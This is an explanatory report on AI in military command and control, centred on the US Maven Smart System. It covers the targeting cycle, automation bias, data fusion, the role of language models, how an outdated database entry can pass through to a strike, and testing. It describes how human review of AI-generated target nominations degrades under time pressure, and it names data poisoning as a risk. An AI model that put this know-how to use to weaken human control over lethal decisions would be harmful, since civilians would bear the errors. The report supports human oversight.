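# AI in military command and control, and the training of officers to oversee it

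## What is command and control, and where does AI enter it?

Command and control (C2) is the authority, people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs forces. Armed forces have run parts of it on computers for decades. Since the late 2010s they have added software that learns from data, which now picks out vehicles in drone footage, merges reports from many sensors, drafts plans and suggests targets. In *AI in Military C2-Systems*, an overview from NATO's centre of expertise on command, Van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues list examples from the United States, Israel, Ukraine and Russia. *Beyond Targeting*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites press reports that one of them, the American Maven Smart System, helped sustain the pace of strikes in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. The United States and Israel both say that a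 person still decides whether to strike. Much therefore depends on how well that person understands the software and on how armed forces train officers to question it.

### Commanders, staffs and the chain of command

A commander decides what a force should achieve, which risks it will take, who gets scarce resources and when the plan has to change. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a doctrine manual, treats command as personal, held by an individual rather than a headquarters. But no individual can read every report or write every order, so a staff supports the commander. Intelligence officers assess the enemy, operations officers turn aims into plans and orders and track their progress, and legal advisers check proposed targets. They present their work to the commander in a regular schedule of meetings and briefings, called the headquarters' "battle rhythm".

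The researchers Carol McCann and Ross Pigeau, whom van Rijn and colleagues quote, define command as a creative expression of human will and control as the structures and processes that command devises to manage risk. By these definitions, most military AI today is a tool of control. Disputes begin when its output also starts to shape the commander's will.

Military authority passes down a chain of command. In a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, sets direction and limits. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe passes these on to the commander of a joint task force, who directs the commanders of the land, sea and air components. Each level can delegate part of its authority to the level below, including the authority to approve a strike. Under US Army doctrine, a commander who delegates a decision is still responsible for it. Van Rijn and colleagues hold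 that the commander's responsibility is the same when an AI system has contributed to the decision.

Commanders have long had to decide how much to leave to subordinates. The American army and many others favour mission command, in which commanders state their intent and subordinates decide how to fulfil it. The commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, which guides subordinates when no order covers the case. The idea of mission command goes back to Prussian reformers, who had noticed that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. In April 1864, for example, Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman, telling him to break up the Confederate army facing him and push into the enemy's interior, but left the plan of campaign to Sherman.

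The U.S. Army manual also describes the Sicily landings of July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered about 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Their task was to form a buffer ahead of an amphibious landing. Small groups did this wherever they landed, cutting communication lines, setting up roadblocks and attacking enemy positions without waiting to regroup. The highest German estimates of their strength were ten times the true figure.

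AI could make this style of command more or less centralized. Matei and Reed (2025) argue in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* that software can condense the reports going up the chain of command and send each unit only the information it needs, which would leave junior commanders freer to act. They also concede that a general who can see every platoon on a screen will be tempted to direct each one.

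### One strike, from aim to assessment

The targeting cycle is the series of steps a force repeats to set aims, find and check targets, assign weapons, strike and assess the result. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides it into six phases, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff teach almost the same six. In an invented example of the cycle, drones have filmed lorries arriving at night at a warehouse on the edge of a town, and intelligence officers suspect it is an ammunition depot.

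In the first phase, the task force commander sets the intent, objectives and limits of the whole effort. The aim might be, for example, to cut the enemy's artillery fire within a week. The staff identifies the kinds of target that would serve that aim, from sets the North Atlantic Council has approved, and decides how to measure success. At this stage, software can forecast enemy movement, and language models can draft briefings or suggest courses of action. Under US Army doctrine, commanders prepare the statement of intent themselves.

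Current AI is used most in the next step, target development. An image-recognition model marks the lorries in thousands of frames of video. Other programs combine those sightings with intercepted calls and radar tracks, and the result may lead to a target nomination, which is a proposal to treat a person, object or place as a target, made before anyone has approved a strike. The staff must then record what the proposed target is, where it is, what function it has and why it matters to the enemy. Operations officers lead a further check, called validation, that the target fits the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement, and that the sources behind it are credible. They also consult the no-strike list, which names places that law or policy protects. A detection model can count lorries, but whether they carry shells or flour has to be inferred from the pattern of sightings,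 and the lawfulness of the strike depends on the answer.

In the third phase, planners consider what the force could do about a validated target and what harm could result. Specialists match a munition to the building, which is called weaponeering, and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Software can rank pairings of weapon and target and calculate the likely damage, but in 2023 the chief technology officer of US Central Command acknowledged that Maven's AI underperformed at choosing weapons and the best order of attack. Harm is especially hard to estimate for an ammunition depot, because the stored ammunition may explode and spread the damage well beyond the bomb's own blast.

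In phase four, the commander decides which targets to approve. The approved list, in order of priority, is a formal order to the component commands to engage those targets. A program may have proposed the ranking. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the humanitarian law of war, says in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024) that the outputs of such systems may inform a decision on whether a target is lawful but must not replace human judgement.

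In phase five the air component adds the depot to its tasking order, aircrews plan the mission, and headquarters staffs monitor events and redirect aircraft if priorities change. AI can watch the site and raise an alert if, for example, a bus pulls up outside. Some targets appear too late for this sequence, and NATO handles them through "dynamic targeting", normally within the current 24 hours. If the lorries start loading to leave, the staff has to finish the same checks quickly. Fast software is therefore most attractive when the staff has the least time to question it.

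Assessment is the last phase of the cycle. Staff check whether the strike destroyed the building, whether the building stopped working as a depot, and whether the enemy's artillery fire fell. Comparing images quickly shows whether the building was destroyed, but reveals little about the other two. It can also leave an early mistake uncorrected, because a picture of a ruined warehouse doesn't prove that the warehouse held ammunition. NATO doctrine includes civilian casualty tracking in this phase, and the findings inform the next round. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) points out that in practice the phases overlap, run backwards and sometimes happen all at once.

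### Advice and autonomy

Nearly everything that software did for the depot strike was decision support. A decision-support system analyses data and offers information or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. It can describe ("there are twelve lorries"), predict ("they will leave by dawn") or recommend ("strike at 03:00"). An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can identify, select and attack a target without further human intervention once someone activates it. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines.

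According to Blanchard and Bruun, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, an autonomous weapon enters the cycle only when the mission is executed, whereas a decision-support system can affect several phases. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a warehouse, an attack may follow directly, but the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only when somebody acts on it. That person is the safeguard, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that relying heavily on the system can turn them into a passive approver.

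*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) rejects the idea that such software merely assists. Drawing on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, it argues that using the software to identify, select and nominate targets can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. The evidence on the Israeli systems comes largely from journalists' interviews with intelligence personnel, so the details are open to dispute. The general argument does not depend on all of them, because a commander who chooses from a list of targets is already relying heavily on the people or software that compiled it.

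Two common phrases describe the human role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so no aircraft attacks a depot until an officer agrees. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene, as when software moves a surveillance drone from one site to the next and an officer can call it back. Neither phrase covers what the person knows. An officer with ten seconds to decide and no means of checking is still in the loop, which is why much of the policy debate now uses the more demanding phrase "meaningful human control".

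### What the word "AI" covers

Decision-support software dates from the 1970s. Early systems used intricate decision trees, with rules that specialists wrote by hand. One rule might trigger a warning whenever a proposed target is within 500 metres of a hospital. Anyone can read the rule and argue about the distance, but the system gives no warning if the hospital is missing from the map.

In machine learning, developers instead show a program many labelled examples, such as images with and without military lorries, and adjust it until its answers fit the labels. Nobody writes the resulting rule or can simply read it from the program. The program's performance depends on how closely the battlefield resembles the examples, so a model that does well over open desert may do badly over a snow-covered town. Large language models, the newest of the three, learn from vast quantities of text and generate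 text in reply. They can summarise forty reports on the warehouse or draft the order to strike it, but they can also produce a false sentence that reads as smoothly as a true one.

A general question such as "is the AI reliable?" has no useful answer across such different programs. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with products already on sale. Clearview AI's face recognition raises worries about false matches and about bias tied to people's appearance. Primer's software for analysing intercepted speech has little to do with appearance, but it may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious, so an objection to one product may not apply to the other. Wood and colleagues would like people to avoid the word "AI" in the debate as far as possible and name the particular system and its use.

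That advice is sound but hard to apply, because a single product often mixes several kinds of AI. Palantir says its MetaConstellation platform combines image-recognition models, alerts triggered by rules the user sets, and an interface that takes questions in plain language. An officer who receives a warning about the depot from such a platform needs to know whether it came from a rule that somebody can inspect, a statistical match, or generated text.

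### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, the software labels a warehouse an ammunition store, and an analyst approves the target nomination despite having a photograph of flour sacks on the loading bay. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. The screen might show no protected site nearby because the map is older than the clinic next door, and nobody checks for one. Matei and Reed add that people are especially prone to overtrust AI that has proved reliable. Better software may therefore leave its users less prepared when it fails.

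The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good. For example, after two false alarms about civilians near the depot, a watch officer ignores a third warning that is correct. Van Rijn and colleagues describe a related reaction, in which commanders may hesitate over an unconventional finding, or disregard it, if they cannot verify it. When lives depend on a claim they cannot check, commanders have some reason to set it aside.

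Calibrated trust lies between the two and means relying on a system only as far as it is reliable at the task. A well-calibrated officer would rely on the lorry count from a clear daylight image, rely less on a count made through cloud, and give little weight to the program's prediction about the cargo. The officer needs to know the error rate for each of those tasks, which a single accuracy figure for the whole system does not give. Even a high figure can leave many errors. Van Rijn and colleagues suggest that success in 80 to 90 per cent of target identifications could still have a large effect in a major war. If that is the share of correct nominations, every thousand would include 100 to 200 wrong ones for people to catch.

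### Why armed forces want it

The first reason usually given for using AI in command and control is that satellites, drones and intercepts produce more data than any staff can read. Matei and Reed cite research by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis in which the quality of decisions rises with the amount of information up to a point and then falls. Software that filters well could keep a commander near that point. Somebody must still decide what the software filters out, and the commander may never learn what was discarded.

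Speed also matters in command and control. Military thinking on the subject draws heavily on the American colonel John Boyd, who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop), in which the side that completes the cycle faster gains the advantage. According to public reports that Matei and Reed cite, turning satellite imagery into strike recommendations once took 12 hours and takes less than a minute with Maven. These figures don't measure how often the recommendations are right or how long a person then spends on them.

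*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that emphasising speed misreads Boyd, who considered orientation the most important part of the cycle. Orientation is the experience, culture and judgement through which people make sense of what they observe. The article also claims that AI cannot reliably help people understand a strategic situation. That claim predates the current generation of language models and is now too sweeping, but the point about Boyd still holds. Receiving the report on the depot sooner speeds up observation, but the headquarters may understand the town no better than before.

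Armed forces also hope to manage with fewer people. Van Rijn and colleagues report that a single targeting centre employed more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and an organisation of that size is expensive to run. Much of the work in such a centre is sorting and copying that software can take over. But a staff officer who compares reports by hand may also notice that two of them conflict, so a smaller headquarters needs another way to make that check.

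## How does an AI-enabled command system turn data into options for a commander?

The best-documented system of this kind is the US Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage that its analysts had no time to watch. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after employee protests. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over and has built the platform since. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). It implies that the system has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in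 October 2026. About 5,500 marines had used it in a single month that summer.

Maven is a stack of separate programs. Sensor feeds and intelligence databases are at the bottom. Above them are object detectors, a shared map, a language model, tools for nominating targets and matching weapons to them, and finally a screen where a person gives approval. Each layer uses the output of the layers below it, so an early mistake can reach the approval screen.

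### Feeds and databases

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to Maven in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Some sources are live, such as drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Others are files that analysts prepared long before any war. One of these is a list of possible targets that the United States has compiled over decades, according to former military officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). For the depot, these sources might supply a video of the yard and a database entry with the building's coordinates and function.

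An officer can often see that a live feed has failed, because the picture freezes or cloud covers the town, but a database entry looks the same ten years after an analyst writes it. The approving officer can tell how old it is only by reading the date somebody last checked it, if the screen shows one. An enemy can also corrupt the data. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a study for the Danish armed forces, list such "data poisoning" among the main risks, along with opaque commercial models and reviewers who have more data than they can handle.

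### Object detection

Computer-vision models then search the imagery for vehicles, people and equipment. Maven shows each detection in a yellow box, and analysts can confirm or correct its label. The output for the depot is a set of boxes labelled as lorries, with their positions and times.

A detector can mark the wrong thing or miss an object. An analyst who has the image can spot a false alarm, because the box the detector drew has no lorry in it. But the detector draws no box around an object it misses, so the officer who approves the strike would have no hint that it had overlooked a bus under the trees.

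False alarms can also outnumber correct detections when the objects sought are rare, even if a detector's error rates are fairly low. Suppose that 10,000 vehicles pass through the footage and 100 of them are military. A detector that finds 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the others will mark 90 military vehicles and 495 others. Only about 15 per cent of the vehicles it marks are military, and people have to remove the rest before anything reaches a commander.

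The public accuracy figures for Maven describe models that developers have since replaced, so they don't show how well it performs today. In tests reported in 2024, the system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Accuracy probably still depends on the surroundings. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), reports that models' success rates fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Ukrainian snow and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused problems. Retraining is laborious because a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images.

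Newer figures of this kind are hard to find. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war. CSIS writes that the system can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this.

Operators who work with the imagery every day do notice some failures. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven, Probasco (2024) found that soldiers had spotted a detector getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. Some operators switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. Calibrating trust this way depends on seeing the detector's boxes beside the raw images, and a commander who receives a finished nomination usually sees neither.

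### One map

Before Maven, analysts collected reports from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that analysts had spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Maven puts the sources on one map. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that this map replaced "eight or nine systems".

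To combine reports from different sources, which is called fusion, the software must decide which ones concern the same object. A drone sees a lorry at 02:10, radar picks up a moving vehicle at 02:12, and somebody makes a phone call nearby. If all three belong together, the staff has learned a good deal about one lorry. But if the software includes a call that came from a passing taxi, the map links an innocent driver to the depot. The map can also show an old position as if it were current, and an area that no sensor covers can look empty.

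These mistakes are harder to see after fusion. An analyst comparing two printed reports might notice that they disagree, but a single symbol on a map hides the disagreement unless the designers display it. The officer can still open the underlying reports if the system allows it. Probasco describes how Maven restricts data and changes the interface according to a user's role and security clearance. This lets allies share a picture safely, but two people looking at the same symbol may not have access to the same evidence.

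### The language model

From late 2024, the language model inside Maven was Anthropic's Claude. Accounts of its role differ. Albergotti describes it scanning and summarising relevant documents. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* calls it an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. Klare describes a larger role, writing that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance.

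Both descriptions could be true of the same software. Suppose an officer types "show me the sites supplying the enemy's artillery, most important first". The model may only translate the request into a database search and sort the results. But even though the officer hasn't asked for a recommendation, how the model translates "supplying" and "important" determines whether the warehouse is third on the list or three-hundredth.

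CSIS also quotes Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government. Batir said that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop possible courses of action. Palantir's documentation lists one tool for analysing uploaded documents, another that provides interactive assistants, and a third for building and releasing new functions without writing code. An officer may therefore be reading the output of a function that a colleague in the same headquarters recently built.

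Omissions from a summary are harder to catch than invented sentences, which anyone can spot by comparing the summary with its source. If the model condenses forty reports on the warehouse and drops the one that mentions a bakery's name on the lorries, the summary will read just as well without it. Manson told NPR (2026) that people had claimed the models' capacity for error could be reined in "rather well", and thought the claim needed continual testing.

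Maven users process too much text for anyone to check all of it. In a sworn statement reported by Air Force Times (2026), Stanley said that they process nearly two billion tokens, the word fragments that language models work with, each day on the Pentagon's top-secret network. That is equivalent to up to six million pages. The statement supported the government's effort to dismiss a lawsuit over a power plant that serves xAI, the maker of the Grok model, so Stanley had reason to stress the technology's importance. Stanley said that Maven uses Grok for targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment, but did not explain in the statement what Grok does in each area.

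By then the Pentagon was replacing Claude, after a dispute with Anthropic over contractual limits on its use. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". According to Michael, Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either, though these remarks don't address accuracy.

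In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), Michael recalled asking what would happen if the software went down, or the model refused a request, in the middle of a fight. Either failure could be dangerous, but the staff would know at once and could turn to another method. Replacing the model can cause problems that are harder to notice. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models is simple, but Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Maven contained multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude. Given the same prompt, another model can select or emphasize different information. The map display may look exactly as before, but staff who have learned where one model tends to go wrong have to learn this again for the next.

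### Nominating the target and matching a weapon

In a demonstration in March 2026, Stanley used Maven to narrow a list of possible targets to one car in a car park. The steps were "Left click, right click, left click", according to a press report quoted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). The detection was then a candidate for attack, and the software could attach its position, imagery and a proposed course of action.

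A detector establishes that a car is present, but nominating the car as a target also implies that it belongs to the enemy or serves a military purpose. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* credits the software with distinguishing friendly forces, enemies and civilians. Camera images are often enough to do this for a tank, because its shape is strong evidence of who owns it, but they provide little evidence of which group three people in an ordinary vehicle belong to.

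An American raid in Syria in 2019 shows how much can depend on that step. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on Manson's book to report that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed near the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, known as Barakat. He told NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and has not released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, Maven detected the vehicle correctly but people misjudged what it was, an error that better image recognition would not have prevented.

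An approving officer can question only the nominations that the software put on the list, and may never reach one that it ranked too low. The ranking depends on weights that somebody chose, perhaps for another operation, and a numbered list doesn't show those weights.

For each nominated target, Maven then proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare these forces by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. Stanley's example ended with a heavy machine gun on an armoured vehicle. For the depot, the output might be three aircraft in order of preference, each with a suitable bomb.

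Errors here are easier to notice than those in the layers below, because the headquarters knows its own forces. If the first aircraft on the list is already returning to base, an air operations officer will probably object. A poor choice of criteria is harder to notice. CSIS reports that the interface also contains information on civilian populations, but a ranking by arrival time will not account for them unless someone has built that in, and the aircraft that can arrive first may carry the largest bomb. Central Command's technology chief said that Maven's AI often fell short of people at choosing weapons in trials in 2023, and no public test establishes how much it has improved.

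### The approval screen

The top layer of the system is a request that moves electronically through the chain of command. Probasco says it goes from intelligence analysts to the people who choose targets, then to the firing units, and back to analysts who examine the damage. The commander sees the depot on the map with a label, a summary, a proposed weapon and a way to approve or reject the request.

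How much people still have to do after that depends on how a force sets up the software. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, Rozouvan gives an example from Palantir representatives. Once a person had approved the target, the platform sent a message over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved and passed on targeting information with a phone or tablet.

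When a person approves a target on screen and the system sends the data straight to the aircraft, a human stays in the loop and there is much less copying in which somebody could mistype a coordinate. But there are also fewer chances for someone to question the target, as a pilot might have done when an officer read the details aloud. The person at the approval screen may be the last one who could examine the evidence.

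The typical failure at this layer is that an officer gives approval without really checking. The system can record who approved and when, but the entry is the same whether or not the officer decided carefully. A log of which sources the officer opened, and for how long, would provide more evidence, but it would not prove that the officer understood them.

### How a wrong entry passes through

Suppose the warehouse really was an ammunition store in 2014, but the army sold it to a flour merchant in 2016 and nobody updated the database. Every program in the system still works as designed.

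The database gives the correct coordinates for the building but still lists it as "ammunition storage", although it is now a flour warehouse. The detector correctly finds twelve lorries, and the map places them at the site, where they seem to confirm the entry. When an officer asks what is known about the building, the language model accurately summarises the entry and three later reports, all of which took the building's function from that entry. The nomination tool copies the category into its form. The weapon-matching program selects a bomb that would destroy the building, and the estimate of civilian harm may assume that few civilians work there because it treats the building as a military store. The commander receives a file that is consistent but wrong about what the building is.

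The lorries are weaker evidence of a depot than they seem. Evidence helps to decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. If nine in ten ammunition depots receive lorries at night, and so do eight in ten food warehouses, an officer who thought the two explanations equally likely should, after seeing the lorries, put the chance of a depot at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. That is an increase of only three percentage points. The sighting looks much more significant on the map because two independent sources appear to agree.

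Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, says in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that these systems are chains of different algorithms, and that the flaws of each feed into the others. If five stages are each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the result is wholly correct only about 77 per cent of the time. But testing the algorithms would not catch the mistake about the flour warehouse, even if every one proved perfect. To catch it, somebody has to compare the entry with evidence that does not derive from it, such as recent ground-level photographs, a business directory or an agent's report.

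Software can help with that comparison. Albergotti's sources say that people normally review planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and that if they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images. But a reviewer who sees only the current image, with the old label on it, has little reason to ask. An outdated record of this sort apparently led to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Running the comparison on every target and searching public sources automatically would make such errors easier to find. It would also generate false alarms, and investigating them would take up some of the time that the system saves.

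### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps's cell had about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell.

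The comparison measures how many people a targeting cell needed to reach a similar level of performance. The ratio is plausible because much of the old work was moving data between machines. Even if the true ratio were half as large, it would matter to any army short of trained staff. Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise.

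The study leaves out operational details because the system is in military use, so readers cannot tell what "performance" meant or how it was measured. It also gives no count of wrong nominations in either case. The Iraq cell worked in a war, with an enemy in hiding and civilians moving around, while the exercises progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Satellites and networks also improved in the twenty years between the two, which may account for some of the saving.

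The figure of 20 also leaves out some of the people whose work the cell relied on. At least 21 software and AI companies helped develop the system, and their engineers sat beside the soldiers in exercises and went with them on deployments. Other people label training images and maintain the target databases. A headquarters that cut its staff to 20 without this support would not get the same result.

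Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the corps' work on Maven, gave a different figure. He said Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, which relays a report in The Economist. A tenth and a hundredth could both be right, because planning a whole campaign involves more argument and judgement than finding and striking a fleeting target, and software saves less of that work.

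Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets US forces could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000, according to an extract of the book relayed by Hvylya. These are claims about capacity from people close to the programme. In the Iran campaign, the actual pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

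At 5,000 targets a day, a single approver working around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each. Army leaders have set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target, which would give one person 3.6 seconds per decision. Twenty people sharing the work equally would each have 72 seconds per decision if they did nothing else. A minute may be enough to reject an obvious false alarm, but it is too short to trace the history of a database entry. The number of nominations a headquarters can responsibly handle therefore depends on how many it can check, which the published efficiency figures do not include.

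### NATO, Ukraine and China

NATO has used its own version, Maven Smart System NATO, since 2025. heise online's *Palantir* lists the system's purposes as battlefield awareness, logistics and target acquisition, and says its components include language models. The alliance is extending the system to more headquarters, and Joint Force Command Norfolk was due to begin integrating it in April or May 2026, according to Rozouvan in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*. A NATO commander gets much the same kind of shared picture as an American one, but the NATO picture depends on what each member state agrees to contribute. An area may look empty on the map because no enemy is there, no sensor covers it, or an ally has not released the data.

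Ukraine's Delta began as a way to let scattered units see the same battle. It is a shared digital map on which drone crews, ground units and intelligence staff report enemy positions, and commanders use it to follow the fighting and coordinate their forces. Software that recognises military equipment in drone video can add to the map. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* attributes the ministry's heavy investment in AI for collecting and processing data to the need to complete every stage of an attack quickly, from detection to assessment. Many of Delta's reports come from people close to the front, who can often be asked what they saw. The reports can still be wrong, and the enemy may have left a reported position by the time a commander acts on it.

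Much less is known about Chinese command systems. The People's Liberation Army says it is pursuing "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI supports command as well as weapons. Chinese military researchers have published work on software that would combine intelligence, answer officers' questions and test plans in simulated battles. In 2024, researchers with ties to the army described ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions that they had built on a language model released by the American company Meta. Such papers show what Chinese researchers want a commander to have, but they do not establish which tools are in service, how accurate they are, or what a Chinese officer sees before approving a strike.

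## What must a headquarters change to embed AI?

To correct the entry for the flour warehouse, somebody had to learn of the sale and change the record. Better software would not have done this, and people do it reliably only when it is their job. Much of the work of embedding AI in a headquarters is organisational work like this. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) makes five recommendations to commanders, all about people and organisations. The American case is the best documented, and since January 2026 the US armed forces have had orders to do this work fast.

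### Who owns the data

An intelligence database often belongs to an agency far from the headquarters that acts on it. Staff who discover that a building has changed hands may have no authority to edit its entry, so they write a note, which may never reach the main database. This reportedly happened before the strike on the school in Minab. Each dataset therefore needs a named owner, a deadline for rechecking every entry, and a way for users to send corrections that the owner must answer.

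If a target list has 20,000 sites and an analyst spends half an hour checking each one once a year, the work takes 10,000 hours, or the full working time of about six analysts. A sensible owner of the list would have them check a rented warehouse, which can change use in a week, more often than a bridge, whose use will probably be the same in twenty years.

A headquarters also has to link records of the same site across separate databases. One may list the warehouse by a facility number, another by coordinates and a third by street address. Software can match them with a rule, such as treating two records within 50 metres of each other as the same site. The rule may merge the warehouse with the clinic next door if the distance is too large, or leave the warehouse with two entries, only one of which gets the correction, if it is too small. Somebody who knows the area has to review the doubtful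 matches, and repeat the review whenever the format of one of the databases changes.

The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, deals mainly with access to data. Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it on 9 January 2026. The strategy gave the services 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The CDAO can order the release of any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and anyone who refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify the refusal to an under secretary.

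These rules should help a staff that has waited months for another service's files. Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer, thinks in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that they solve the problem of finding data but not always the problem of using it. If the Army labels lorries by type and the Navy labels them all "vehicle", somebody has to relabel one set before the other service can retrain or test a model with it. Courtney wants binding standards for "data cards", which record where a dataset came from, how people labelled it and what it lacks. The strategy sets no deadline for checking whether the individual records are still true.

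### Testing for one task in one place

Because a detector's accuracy changes with the landscape, test results apply only to conditions like those of the test. A headquarters that wants to count lorries near a depot needs test images from the region, season and type of camera it will use, and the developer must not have trained the model on those images. According to Courtney, the Pentagon's test manual requires training and test images to be kept separate, since a model can do well on familiar images and badly on new ones.

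The sample also has to be large enough. A detector that errs on one image in 100 will get through 300 images without a mistake about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With roughly 95 per cent confidence, a clean run of 300 therefore supports a claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent, while a clean run of 30 supports only a claim of below 10 per cent. Three hundred frames from one drone flight are closer to a single test than to 300, because they show the same lorries in the same light.

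The manual divides testing into three stages: the model alone, the model inside the larger system, and the system in operational use. A detector could pass the first stage but fail the last if the night shift never looks at the boxes it draws around objects. The results go into an "assurance case", a structured argument that the system is trustworthy enough for particular conditions. The assurance case for the depot might cover counting lorries in clear daylight but exclude counting them through cloud or inferring what they carry.

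Each American service decides for itself how much evidence it needs to certify an AI model. Courtney gives the example of a program that the Air Force has certified for monitoring aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, its testers would start again and would not have to read the Air Force's results. Some repetition is worthwhile because turbines at sea operate in a different setting. But a joint headquarters may use models that passed quite different tests, and its officers need to know which tests each model passed.

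### When the model changes

The January strategy requires the CDAO to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. There is a good argument for this requirement, since models have improved so quickly that a staff using last year's version will make mistakes it would avoid with a newer one.

The obstacle is the "authorisation to operate", the security approval that software needs before it can run on a military network. Courtney found that approval routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services examined. The Army may need a separate approval to use the software in the field. If a supplier releases a version every three months and approval takes six, users are always about two versions behind.

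Hegseth's answer was a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Courtney objects that the board acts only after a project is stuck, and proposes standing tiers of review instead. Office chatbots would get an automated check within 72 hours, intelligence analysis aids would get a 15-day review, and targeting software would still need a full assurance case. But one language model can do all three jobs, so a headquarters would have to stop staff from using a model approved for summarising emails to summarise the evidence on a target.

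Whatever the approval process, a headquarters can keep its own file of past cases with known answers and test every new version of a model on it before anyone uses that version in operations. The total score is not enough, because a version that is better overall can still make new errors. Suppose the old version got 90 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 94, having corrected eight errors and made four new ones. Officers who had learned to trust the old version on those four cases would be wrong to trust the new one on them. They need to see the list of new errors, and if all four involve protected sites, the commander may prefer to delay the switch.

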